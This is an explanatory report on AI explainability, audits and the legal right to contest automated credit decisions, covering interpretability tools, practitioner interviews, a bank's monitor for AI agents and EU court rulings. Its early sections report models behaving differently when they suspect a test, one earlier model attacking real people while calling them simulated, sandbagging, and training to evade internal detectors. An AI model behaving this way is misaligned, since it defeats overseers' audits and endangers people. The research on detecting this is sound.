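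Suppose a faulty model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in half of its other conversations. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of an auditor's conversations, it will misbehave in only 2 per cent of them. An auditor who ran 100 conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The figure for Mythos 5.2 does not show that it behaves this way, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

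A model's own statements are a poor way to find out whether it has a fault. During one of UK AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

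Internal evidence is more valuable in these circumstances because it could reveal whether suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic already looks for this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the company's finding that, in about 29 per cent of transcripts, an earlier model privately considered whether it was being tested.

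For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored whether the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts met this standard, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The figures of 96, 29 and 43 per cent measure different things and do not form a trend.

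In the same LessWrong post, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers could estimate this effect by suppressing the internal features that represent being in a test, then checking whether misbehaviour became more common. Hua and co-authors pursued a similar idea in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025).

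Internal evidence can also mislead, as when the probes reacted to double negatives. It may lose its value if developers use it during training. The sandbagging exercise prohibited the first team from training its models to evade internal detectors, because earlier research had shown that such training can succeed. An internal test is therefore most informative about a model that has not been trained to evade it.

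### Who can look inside

The debate over how much access auditors need predates most of these experiments. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot audit a system rigorously if they can only submit inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* took this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It noted that stronger access carries greater risks, and did not settle which audits need it.

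The later exercises suggest that access should be divided more finely than into black-box and internal. The best tool in AuditBench did not read the model's internals, but it needed control over the raw text that the model received. The ordinary chat tools that reached 35.5 per cent offered no such control. A provider could therefore improve an audit considerably by giving auditors this control, without revealing any internal values. For sandbagging, the most effective method was to train the model, which requires either a copy of its weights or a provider willing to run the training. Repairing hiring bias required changing internal values, which Karvonen and Marks could do only for models with public weights. They measured the commercial models' bias but did not attempt to repair it.

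Outsiders can read a result such as Anthropic's 43 per cent, but when a model is closed they cannot check the internal evidence behind it. Sometimes they cannot test the model before its release either. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that the company had bypassed the institute for the first time, although the institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. A lender that uses a closed model through an online service may also lack access to the model's internals, and so have none to show an auditor even if it wants to cooperate.

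## Interviews and surveys on how explanations are used

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied who receives explanations at work, which experiments on how people use explanations can't show. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, which they believed was the first such study, they interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. They found that the engineers who built the models received most of the explanations and used them for debugging.

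### Explanations for engineers

About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. They hoped explanations would help them find faults, get models through internal audits and answer customers' complaints. The other 30 or so came from about 20 organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes companies, universities and civil society groups. About half of this second group were research scientists or engineers, so engineers' uses were probably more visible in the findings.

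Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the person the decision was about. Even the one counterfactual method on the list, for a model concerning access to Medicare, served engineers. Feature attribution was by far the most common method, usually with Shapley values, and no interviewee had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole.

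Interviewees said they didn't show explanations to outsiders because some took too long to compute, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and an explanation could leak private data. Explanations also often contradicted what subject experts expected. Many organisations took the experts' judgement as the standard, and some had experts check explanations before users saw them. Such a check can test whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model. A lender that released only explanations its experts found sensible would probably hold back one that showed a phone prefix and some shop codes lowering a credit score.

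Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) describe a one-day workshop in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*. It brought together 33 people from five countries, including 15 machine learning developers, 9 policymakers and 6 legal experts. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that organisations were not using explanation methods to inform people outside the organisation. A participant from a financial institution said that data scientists would use explanations only when they had to.

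### Newer surveys, and compliance in finance

These findings are old, and later studies allow only a rough check on them. *Position* (2026) reports a survey in which 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods each described a recent project. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model, while only 3 mentioned compliance with regulations. Debugging is therefore still a common purpose. The trust figure is harder to interpret because the trust could be a customer's or a colleague's. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) draws on interviews with experts in companies and universities and was, by its own account, the first qualitative study of how people use explanations of language-processing models in practice.

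Compliance mattered far more to the people interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025). The 20 participants included executives, developers and regulators. The researchers began with contacts from their EU-funded research network and social media, then asked participants to suggest others. Everyone had worked with an AI system in finance for at least six consecutive months, and the sample leaned towards Europe.

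Each participant ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Evite and colleagues used the rankings to start a discussion and based their conclusions on the reasons people gave. Participants generally saw accuracy and compliance as requirements a system has to meet before its other qualities matter. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability "you would just not get the approval", and another participant said explanations were "for the regulator mostly".

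The contrast with the 3 out of 34 probably reflects whom the researchers asked, since a bank has a supervisor who can object to a model and many researchers do not. So, at least in finance, engineers are no longer the only important audience. End users seem to get much shorter explanations, such as the consultant's example, "no, because your balance is too low", while the auditors and developers who trace a decision back through earlier steps get more technical ones.

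Several participants said that SHAP was not intuitive for colleagues outside data science. One showed SHAP plots for a credit model to a business team that was used to regression coefficients, the fixed weights in a linear formula. The team did not understand the plots, so the participant sorted the variables by hand according to whether their effects were linear, inverse or complex. Another participant used language models to rewrite Shapley values in plainer words. A third warned that such text may have little to do with the actual input, and that people must keep checking it.

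Like the invented lender's model, the credit model behind those plots relied partly on traces of clients' behaviour, such as app logins and use of cash machines. It scored clients in Asia for pre-approved credit, and the bank's credit card base grew by 40 per cent. Another participant described regulation in the region as weak and said of questions about how a model works, "I don't really get the questions". If such traces combined into a neighbourhood detector, the business team would not learn of it from the label "complex", and a supervisor who asked no questions would not find it either.

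### Supervisors of financial crime detection

Banks use software to flag transactions that may involve money laundering, and investigators decide which ones to report. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), a study of banks and supervisory authorities, found that investigators received the most important input variables with each alert and checked the alert against many other sources. The supervisors had no fixed definition of a sufficient explanation and judged each case separately. At that time, concerns about explainability had not stopped banks from using more complex models to flag transactions.

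How much people want to know about a model's decisions seems to depend on what the model does. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) uses interviews to compare two models, one that automatically closed low-risk alerts and one that helped investigators finish their reports sooner. People were more interested in how the first model reached its decisions, and dedicated investigators still checked the alerts it had closed. This makes sense, because an investigator who reads every case can notice a bad recommendation, but without these checks nobody would look at an alert that the software had closed.

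For *AI is Entering Regulated Territory* (2024), Astrid Bertrand and colleagues held workshops in which 13 supervisors and 6 banking professionals worked through scenarios. Using the workshops and an analysis of the law, they identified the anti-money-laundering duties that conflict with opaque models, and seven needs that supervisors have when a bank must justify a model. They treat an explanation as evidence for that justification, so a merely plausible explanation would not be enough.

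Carnot TSN's *XAI-4-AML Chair* (2025), an account of the French research programme that included Bertrand's doctoral thesis, describes one of these conflicts. A bank has to map the risks its customers pose and prove that its monitoring system covers each of them. With conventional software, it can point to several hundred written scenarios and their rules, but a learned model has no such list. The bank could explain a single alert by saying that someone who does not handle cash at work deposited 10,000 euros in cash, but that would not show that the model can detect a different kind of laundering. The bank would have to explain the whole model, or test it on invented cases of every risk.

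Winston Maxwell, a law professor who co-directed the programme, said that the French supervisor could not yet define precisely what it required of AI. He also warned that too many explanations from a model may make an auditor less vigilant. He inferred this from an experiment in Bertrand's thesis in which a chatbot recommended insurance. The supervisor and a large bank were both partners in the programme, so its findings may reflect institutions that were already willing to discuss AI.

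### Explanation and contestation in the public sector

A supervisor can ask a bank for more evidence, but a person who wants to challenge a decision often has only what the institution chooses to disclose. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts in AI regulation and design how explanation and contestation are connected. They recruited the experts from European universities and public institutions through their own networks, direct invitations and other participants' suggestions. Each expert sorted 40 cards naming ways to explain or contest a decision, then discussed the French family benefits agency's algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, from the viewpoints of the agency and of a fictional beneficiary flagged by the algorithm.

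The experts in a study by Schmude and colleagues broadly agreed that explanation and contestation both serve to empower citizens, but they used "explanation" in two senses. Schmude and colleagues call an explanation descriptive if it describes how a system works, and normative if it gives the reasons for a decision and for using the system at all, and identifies who is responsible. The experts considered normative explanations more useful for contestation, because a description of how a decision came about does not show that it was legitimate.

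By this definition, both the counterfactual figure of 90,000 and the mechanistic finding about the neighbourhood detector are descriptive. To give a normative explanation, the lender would have to say why it was entitled to penalise a neighbourhood. But nobody can demand that reason until someone has found the detector, so descriptive explanations matter more for contesting decisions than the experts' remarks suggest.

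The experts also thought that people who individually challenge decisions about themselves rarely change the system. They thought joint action, such as a class action, could achieve more, but saw it as underexplored in the EU. The credit model supports their view, because a resident with a weak individual case could still join others in challenging the neighbourhood penalty.

The experts mentioned some problems that no explanation can fix, such as systems that agencies deliberately design to punish people, systems that mostly target vulnerable groups, and complaint procedures that people cannot find or use without help. One expert predicted that institutions that explained themselves properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation", which gives them a reason to explain less. Another said that technical explanations are often missing only because nobody thought about them at the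 start of a project.

### A mechanistic monitor at Barclays

There is much less evidence about mechanistic tools outside AI companies. In *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024) described potential applications in financial services. Tatsat and Shater (2025), who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, still called the approach "not yet widely adopted" in *Beyond the Black Box*. They have since developed a way to use it to monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software, for example to place a trade.

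In a second paper with the same main title, Tatsat and Shater (2026) describe how the monitor works. Just before the agent takes its next step, the monitor reads internal values from several layers and uses sparse autoencoders to break them into features. One linear classifier uses these features to predict whether the step requires a software tool, and another predicts whether the next action carries a low, medium or high risk. They envisage that a high score would block the action or require a person's approval.

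The monitor was tested on two models with public weights. The first classifier correctly judged whether a tool was needed in 75.3 per cent of steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The second classifier looks more accurate, but most actions in the test were low-risk, so labelling every action "low" would have been almost as accurate.

| Risk classifier | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
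|---|---|---|
| Correct risk level | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Correct if the answer were always "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk actions recognised | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The classifier recognised about 70 per cent of the high-risk actions, while a monitor that always answered "low" would recognise none. However, it may have learned to recognise the topic of authentication instead of danger. Tatsat and Shater used keywords to assign the risk levels and counted actions involving authentication as high-risk, and the five strongest risk features they list for Gemma all concern passwords, logins or accounts. One of the five for GPT-OSS is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which an auditor would find hard to connect with risk.

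On data like that used for training, classifiers that read the internal values directly were more accurate than those that used features, much as in Google DeepMind's tests on harmful requests. Tatsat and Shater prefer features because an auditor could trace a warning to a labelled feature. Their experiments measured the classifiers' performance, not whether auditors could use the labels. When they removed features, they observed the effect on the monitor's prediction, not on the agent's action. Their results therefore help explain why the monitor raises an alarm, but do not yet explain mechanistically what the agent does. Tatsat and Shater leave interventions on the agent to future work.

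The method appears to be at the research stage. The paper tested it on existing datasets and discusses its use in a live system only as a proposal. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, published on 19 October, also called it a "research setup". Four days later, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) presented a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, in which the analysts Shater and Tatsat discussed the method. The security company Zenity Labs has similar plans. Its *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* describes research on detecting destructive actions before an agent carries them out, even if the agent never mentions them in its text. The research builds on the company's earlier use of mechanistic methods to detect attackers, and one requirement is a false-alarm rate low enough not to disrupt normal work.

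### The missing decision subjects

The two studies led by Bhatt, the 2026 survey, the finance interviews, Bertrand's workshops and the interviews on public-sector AI had about 170 participants in total. None recruited people because a model had made a decision about them. Evite and colleagues recognised the public as a separate group with its own needs, but limited their study to professionals.

At a workshop that Bhatt and colleagues held in 2020, some participants discussed software that screens applications to rent a flat. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use an explanation to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would continue to be refused. If they were right, explanations meant to provide recourse could widen the gap between the two groups. But this was a guess about how decision subjects would behave, made by people who mostly build, study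 or regulate such systems.

Recruiting through professional networks also favours people who already take an interest in explanations, and interviews record only what those people say they do. A bank employee has good reason to call compliance non-negotiable even if it isn't always. Some interviewees were more candid, such as a research scientist in the first study by Bhatt and colleagues, who said that senior managers had promoted explainability, though it sometimes became a mere checkbox. Lenders' records could be stronger evidence than interviews if they showed how many refused applicants asked for an explanation, what they received, and how often the lender then changed its decision.

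## Law and court rulings on contesting a decision

In the European Union, people can demand an explanation when an automated system decides against them. One such demand, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract, reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Its judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), settled several questions about what a company must tell the person concerned.

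### A contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

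In October 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. The company gave CK no further information, yet the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court found clear signs that what D&B had told her was untrue. The information she had received, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford 10 euros a month. D&B's explanation was easy to follow, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

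The Vienna court thought that only an expert could determine what D&B had to disclose, and appointed one. The expert said that D&B had to disclose at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after CK's score, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether EU law entitled CK to this much information.

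### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits in principle decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

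Credit agencies responded that they only calculate scores and that lenders make the decisions. The German agency SCHUFA made this argument in a dispute with a woman whom a lender had refused a loan. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it called the elements of the calculation and their weights a trade secret. The German court handling her case saw a gap in the law if this argument held, because the agency would not owe her an explanation and the bank would be unable to provide one. In its judgment of 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, the CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in granting credit. It did here, since banks refused loans in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

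The lender in the credit example decides by the score alone, so its refusals fall within Article 22. A lender whose loan officers often depart from the score could argue that Article 22 does not cover its decisions, and a refused applicant would struggle to prove how often the officers depart from it.

### An explanation that is true and intelligible

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. In CK's case, the CJEU compared the word "meaningful" across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses one for "relevant", the Spanish and Polish stress importance, and the English and German can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court treated these senses as complementary.

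The Court of Justice of the European Union concluded that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Its main purpose is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used.

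Under these requirements, an explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, a combination that explanations often lack. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so D&B's statement about equal weighting would fall short if the refusal came from a different calculation. The CJEU held that D&B must explain how it obtained the result that was actually used. Handing over the weights of a neural network would not meet the requirement of intelligibility.

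The CJEU also said that, for profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, but it is doubtful that the figure of 90,000 would be enough on its own. It covers only one of the four inputs, so the applicant would not learn that the lender had used a phone prefix and shop codes. A list of the four inputs would fill that gap but would not show how the model combines them. The sentence "We subtract 3 points from customers who have both one of these phone prefixes and one of these shop codes" would be concise, intelligible and faithful.

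The lender can write that sentence only because it knows what the unit h does. A lender with a large network may be unable to write a comparable one, and the judgment does not make clear whether it must investigate the network's internals to do so. The CJEU did refer to a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved", but nothing suggests that it meant the internal parts of a model. It also cited official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to describe their criteria and need not disclose the full algorithm.

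### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception, because the supervisory authority or the court has to weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that claims secrecy must therefore give the information to that authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about third parties, such as the other people's scores on the expert's list. Secrecy can limit what the person receives but should not lead to a refusal of all information.

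Other applicants' results could reveal more than the formula. Suppose the lender gave a court a year of applicants' data and scores. The court's expert could look for pairs of applicants with the same income and payment record but different scores. For example, the expert might find two people with an income of 60 and one missed payment, one with a score of 0 and the other with −3. In every such pair, the person with the lower score would have both the phone prefix and the shop codes. This comparison would reveal the penalty without anyone examining the model's internals.

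### Newer rights in credit law and the AI Act

Two later EU laws contain rights to an explanation that also cover decisions in which a person takes part.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and envisaged consequences |
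| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same, if based on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and to contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to express a view, and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

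The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. The lender's duty to explain applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee signs off each refusal. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision.

Article 18(3) of the directive may be just as useful to the applicant. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, as Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. Shop codes from card records at least concern spending, but a phone prefix is hard to describe as financial information. An applicant who learned that the lender had used the prefix could object without knowing how the model used it.

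Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right against the deployer if they consider that a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. On its wording, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. It is less clear whether anyone can rely on it yet for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the general starting date did not change.

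However, Article 86 may have had little or no effect so far. It concerns a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and a lender could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, and that the legislators postponed specific provisions but not Article 86. The applicant's reading seems slightly better because it gives the August date some effect.

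The Act's treatment of existing systems is a bigger obstacle. Under the official text of the amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. Taken literally, this exempts a private lender from Article 86 as long as it does not significantly redesign the model it uses now.

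For loan applicants, this uncertainty may not matter much. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski argues that this leaves credit scoring to the Consumer Credit Directive. The uncertainty matters more to job and university applicants, because they have no equivalent directive and the GDPR helps them only if the decision was solely automated.

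### Specific reasons in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have for decades entitled people refused credit to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the required score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

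In the credit example, an accurate notice might list a missed payment, a phone prefix and purchases at certain shops. The prefix would surprise an applicant, who might ask about it, so this duty could prompt a challenge that the figure of 90,000 would not. But the notice would not have to state that the prefix and the shops count only in combination, or that the penalty is 3 points.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew this interpretation in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons stayed in the Act and the regulation.

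### Justification, recourse and contestation

None of these laws specifies what information would let a person contest a decision successfully. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, try to answer this by separating three purposes of explanation: justification, recourse and contestation. Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Experts have to establish this for everyone the model might affect, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have. Recourse and contestation both concern a single decision.

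Huang and Grote define a decision as contestable if the person it concerns receives information that could support a demand to revoke it. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, and it need not be an explanation. For example, a statement that the model was very uncertain about an applicant could be enough. For simplicity, they consider only fully automated decisions, because a person who follows or overrules a model's advice may make further mistakes.

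Huang and Grote treat recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial, and conclude that a single counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both. Advice on recourse has to concern things people can change, such as their income, while the grounds for a challenge are often things they can't easily change, such as race, gender or age. Huang and Grote also argue that it is not enough for a lender to reveal only the main reason for a refusal. If an applicant would have been approved had only their race been different, they should be able to challenge the decision even if race was not the main reason.

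### Errors that a counterfactual can miss

Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual would expose each of several kinds of error. Their first example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. The counterfactual "With a better personality test you would have got an interview" would help him, but he would also have to show that his illness had lowered his result and that it was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same test result might not.

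Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. Checking one characteristic at a time would miss this. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so ten doubtful characteristics that could each be changed or left alone would give 1,023 combinations to check.

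A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan called Yaojun, with a counterfactual explanation that the risk would not be high if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so linking them to fatigue is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him a good argument against the prediction, provided that he knows enough about iron, anaemia and his own condition to recognise it.

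Counterfactuals are a poor way to detect incorrect data. If a bank has recorded a mortgage applicant's debt-to-income ratio incorrectly, a counterfactual will alert the applicant only if it mentions that ratio. It would be easier to show people their data and ask whether it is correct. The CJEU has noted that the general right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR already lets people check the accuracy of their data, separately from the right to an explanation.

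Huang and Grote's assessment is slightly more pessimistic than their examples support. In each example, some counterfactual would provide useful evidence, but nobody can say in advance which one a person needs, and the institution that knows the model has no interest in finding out.

### Two faults in one refusal

Suppose that the missed payment on the refused loan applicant's record never happened, and that the lender had confused the applicant with another customer. The figure of 90,000 leaves the payment record unchanged, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. The applicant would discover it only by asking for the data, and the lender would then correct the record and run the model again.

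| Change to the original case | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5 | Refusal |
| Missed payment corrected | −2.5 | Refusal |
| Neighbourhood detector removed | −1.5 | Refusal |
| Both | 0.5 | Approval |

The lender can now truthfully reply that the mistake made no difference. It could have said the same about the detector if the applicant had complained about that first. Because either fault alone was enough for a refusal, only someone who knows about both can show that the applicant should have got the loan. Huang and Grote's example of race and gender has the same structure, except that here one fault is in the data and the other is inside the model.

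Huang and Grote propose letting people subject to a decision ask the model a limited number of their own questions. This would make it harder for an institution to select only harmless counterfactuals, and people could use what they know about themselves. The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Since people may not know what to ask, Huang and Grote also recommend case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. They would help applicants work out what to ask about, much as a doctor helps a patient work out which habits might explain a headache.

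In the credit example, a single question could be enough. Once the lender has corrected the payment record, the applicant can ask what the decision would be with a different phone prefix, and the answer is approval. Before the correction, the answer would have been another refusal, and the applicant might have stopped there. It would help if the lender reported scores as well as decisions, because changing the prefix raises the score by 3 points both before and after the correction.

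The applicant would think of this question only after learning that the lender used phone prefixes, so the duty to reveal which data a system used makes repeated queries much more effective. The answer still would not mention a neighbourhood. The applicant could complain about an apparently arbitrary rule, which is probably enough to trigger a review, but would not yet have evidence of discrimination.

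Huang and Grote did not test their proposal on real applicants. They acknowledge that case workers are expensive, that companies want to protect their secrets, and that people who understand a model can adapt their behaviour to it. Privileged people are usually better able to do this, so the proposal could increase inequality.

### Is a right to explanation worth its cost?

The moral case for such a right is based on the interests of the person affected. According to Huang and Grote, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases it on informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests in dealings with institutions. People need to know the rules so they can plan their lives, and how an institution applied those rules so they can object to mistakes. On this view, failing to explain a refusal wrongs the applicant even if the refusal was correct.

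Some critics consider this too demanding because, in Huang and Grote's summary, it requires more transparency of algorithms than people expect of service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. A loan officer who distrusts a neighbourhood may not admit it or even be aware of it, and no law requires anyone to examine the officer's brain. But the lender can run its model again with h set to 0 and see what changes, a test that is impossible with a loan officer's prejudice. Since evidence about the model is easier to obtain, it is reasonable to ask for more of it.

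Other critics think the right is misdirected. One objection is that explanations of algorithms may not identify what made the difference to a decision. Another is that laypeople lack the statistical and subject knowledge to use them. These critics would rather assess a model's effects on society, or have independent institutions establish its safety before use, much as they do for medicines. The experiments on how people use explanations support the worry about laypeople, but hardly any tested people contesting decisions about themselves.

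Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives take away the individual's agency. A more practical reply is that inspection would be better at finding faults that affect many people, but individual rights are needed for faults that affect only one. An institution that inspected the lender's model could find the neighbourhood detector and have it removed for everyone, which no individual complaint is likely to achieve. But it could not discover that the lender had confused this applicant with another customer, because that fault is not in the model.

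### Reasons instead of technical explanations

Górski accepts that people need reasons but argues that explainable AI supplies the wrong kind. In an August 2026 article, he calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply with the law by providing them without telling the consumer anything useful. He cites studies in which lawyers received texts that marked the passages most relevant to an AI system's classification, and did not know how to interpret the markings.

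Górski's alternative, justifiable AI, distinguishes how someone reaches a conclusion from how they defend it. A judge has to state the facts, the law and the argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe the firing of their neurons or their mood. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report that the expert has decided, and he thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a score. Consumers would receive the facts of their case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and a chain of reasoning that they and a supervisory body could examine.

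Górski cites European guidelines under which a company should explain why each category of data is pertinent. This would improve on the figure of 90,000, because the lender would have to say what a phone prefix has to do with repaying a loan, and might not have a good answer. The applicant could challenge the lender on this without knowing anything about the model's internals. Schmude and colleagues interviewed experts on public-sector AI, who also thought such reasons were more useful for contesting a decision than descriptions of a system.

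The proposal's weakness is that a convincing justification may have little to do with the decision. The lender could write that an applicant with an income of 45,000 and a missed payment did not qualify under its lending policy. The argument would be valid, but the applicant would still know nothing about the detector. An appeal court can review a judge's reasoning by applying the same law to the same facts, but a reader of the lender's letter cannot check whether the stated reasons determined the score. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write such justifications, but he warns that they may invent facts and hopes to control this with a layer of logical rules. Language models also often leave out what influenced their own answers, so the lender would have to check that the stated reasons match the scoring model.

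The ruling in CK's case supports Górski's claim that formulas and weights do not inform consumers. But it also requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied", so a lender could not meet its duty by giving good reasons that played no part in the decision. The ruling may also change the practice of some national courts. Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors across all cases, but an explanation of how a system reached a specific result would normally have to include information about the individual.

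### Mechanistic evidence before a court

An applicant probably couldn't use a diagram of the model's internals, but a court-appointed expert could. The CJEU did not require national courts to appoint experts, but the Vienna court did so on its own initiative. A company that invokes trade secrecy must still give the protected information to the court or the supervisory authority, so an expert could examine the lender's model without the applicant or any competitor seeing it.

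The expert would start from the corrected record, set h to 0 and see the score rise from −2.5 to 0.5. This would show that only the detector was now causing the refusal. The expert could then repeat the test on the lender's other refusals and count how many depended on the detector. The judge and the applicant would need only the conclusion: "The model marks down people from one neighbourhood, and without this the applicant would have got the loan."

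The expert could often get the same result by changing the phone prefix in the input, without intervening inside the model. Mechanistic evidence would add most if the model inferred the neighbourhood from dozens of inputs and nobody knew which ones to change. But in such a large model, the lender's own expert might identify a different circuit, or show that other units take over when h is switched off. The judge would then have to choose between two technical accounts, and might give more weight to a simple comparison of similar applicants.

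Proving that a model penalises a neighbourhood also does not prove that the lender broke the law. Where people live is not usually a protected characteristic, though it can stand in for one. Huang and Grote mention that postcodes can indicate race in highly segregated areas. To argue that a neighbourhood stands in for a protected characteristic, the applicant would need data on who lives there, and the lender would try to show that residents repay less often. An objection that a phone prefix is not relevant financial information avoids this dispute, because it concerns the input rather than what the model infers from it.

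CK pursued her case over a contract worth 120 euros a year. When the CJEU ruled, more than five years had passed since the Austrian decision she was trying to enforce, and the case still had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people are likely to pursue a case this far over a small loan. A supervisory authority is better placed to do so, because under the GDPR it can demand all the information it needs from a company, and its finding could help every affected customer.

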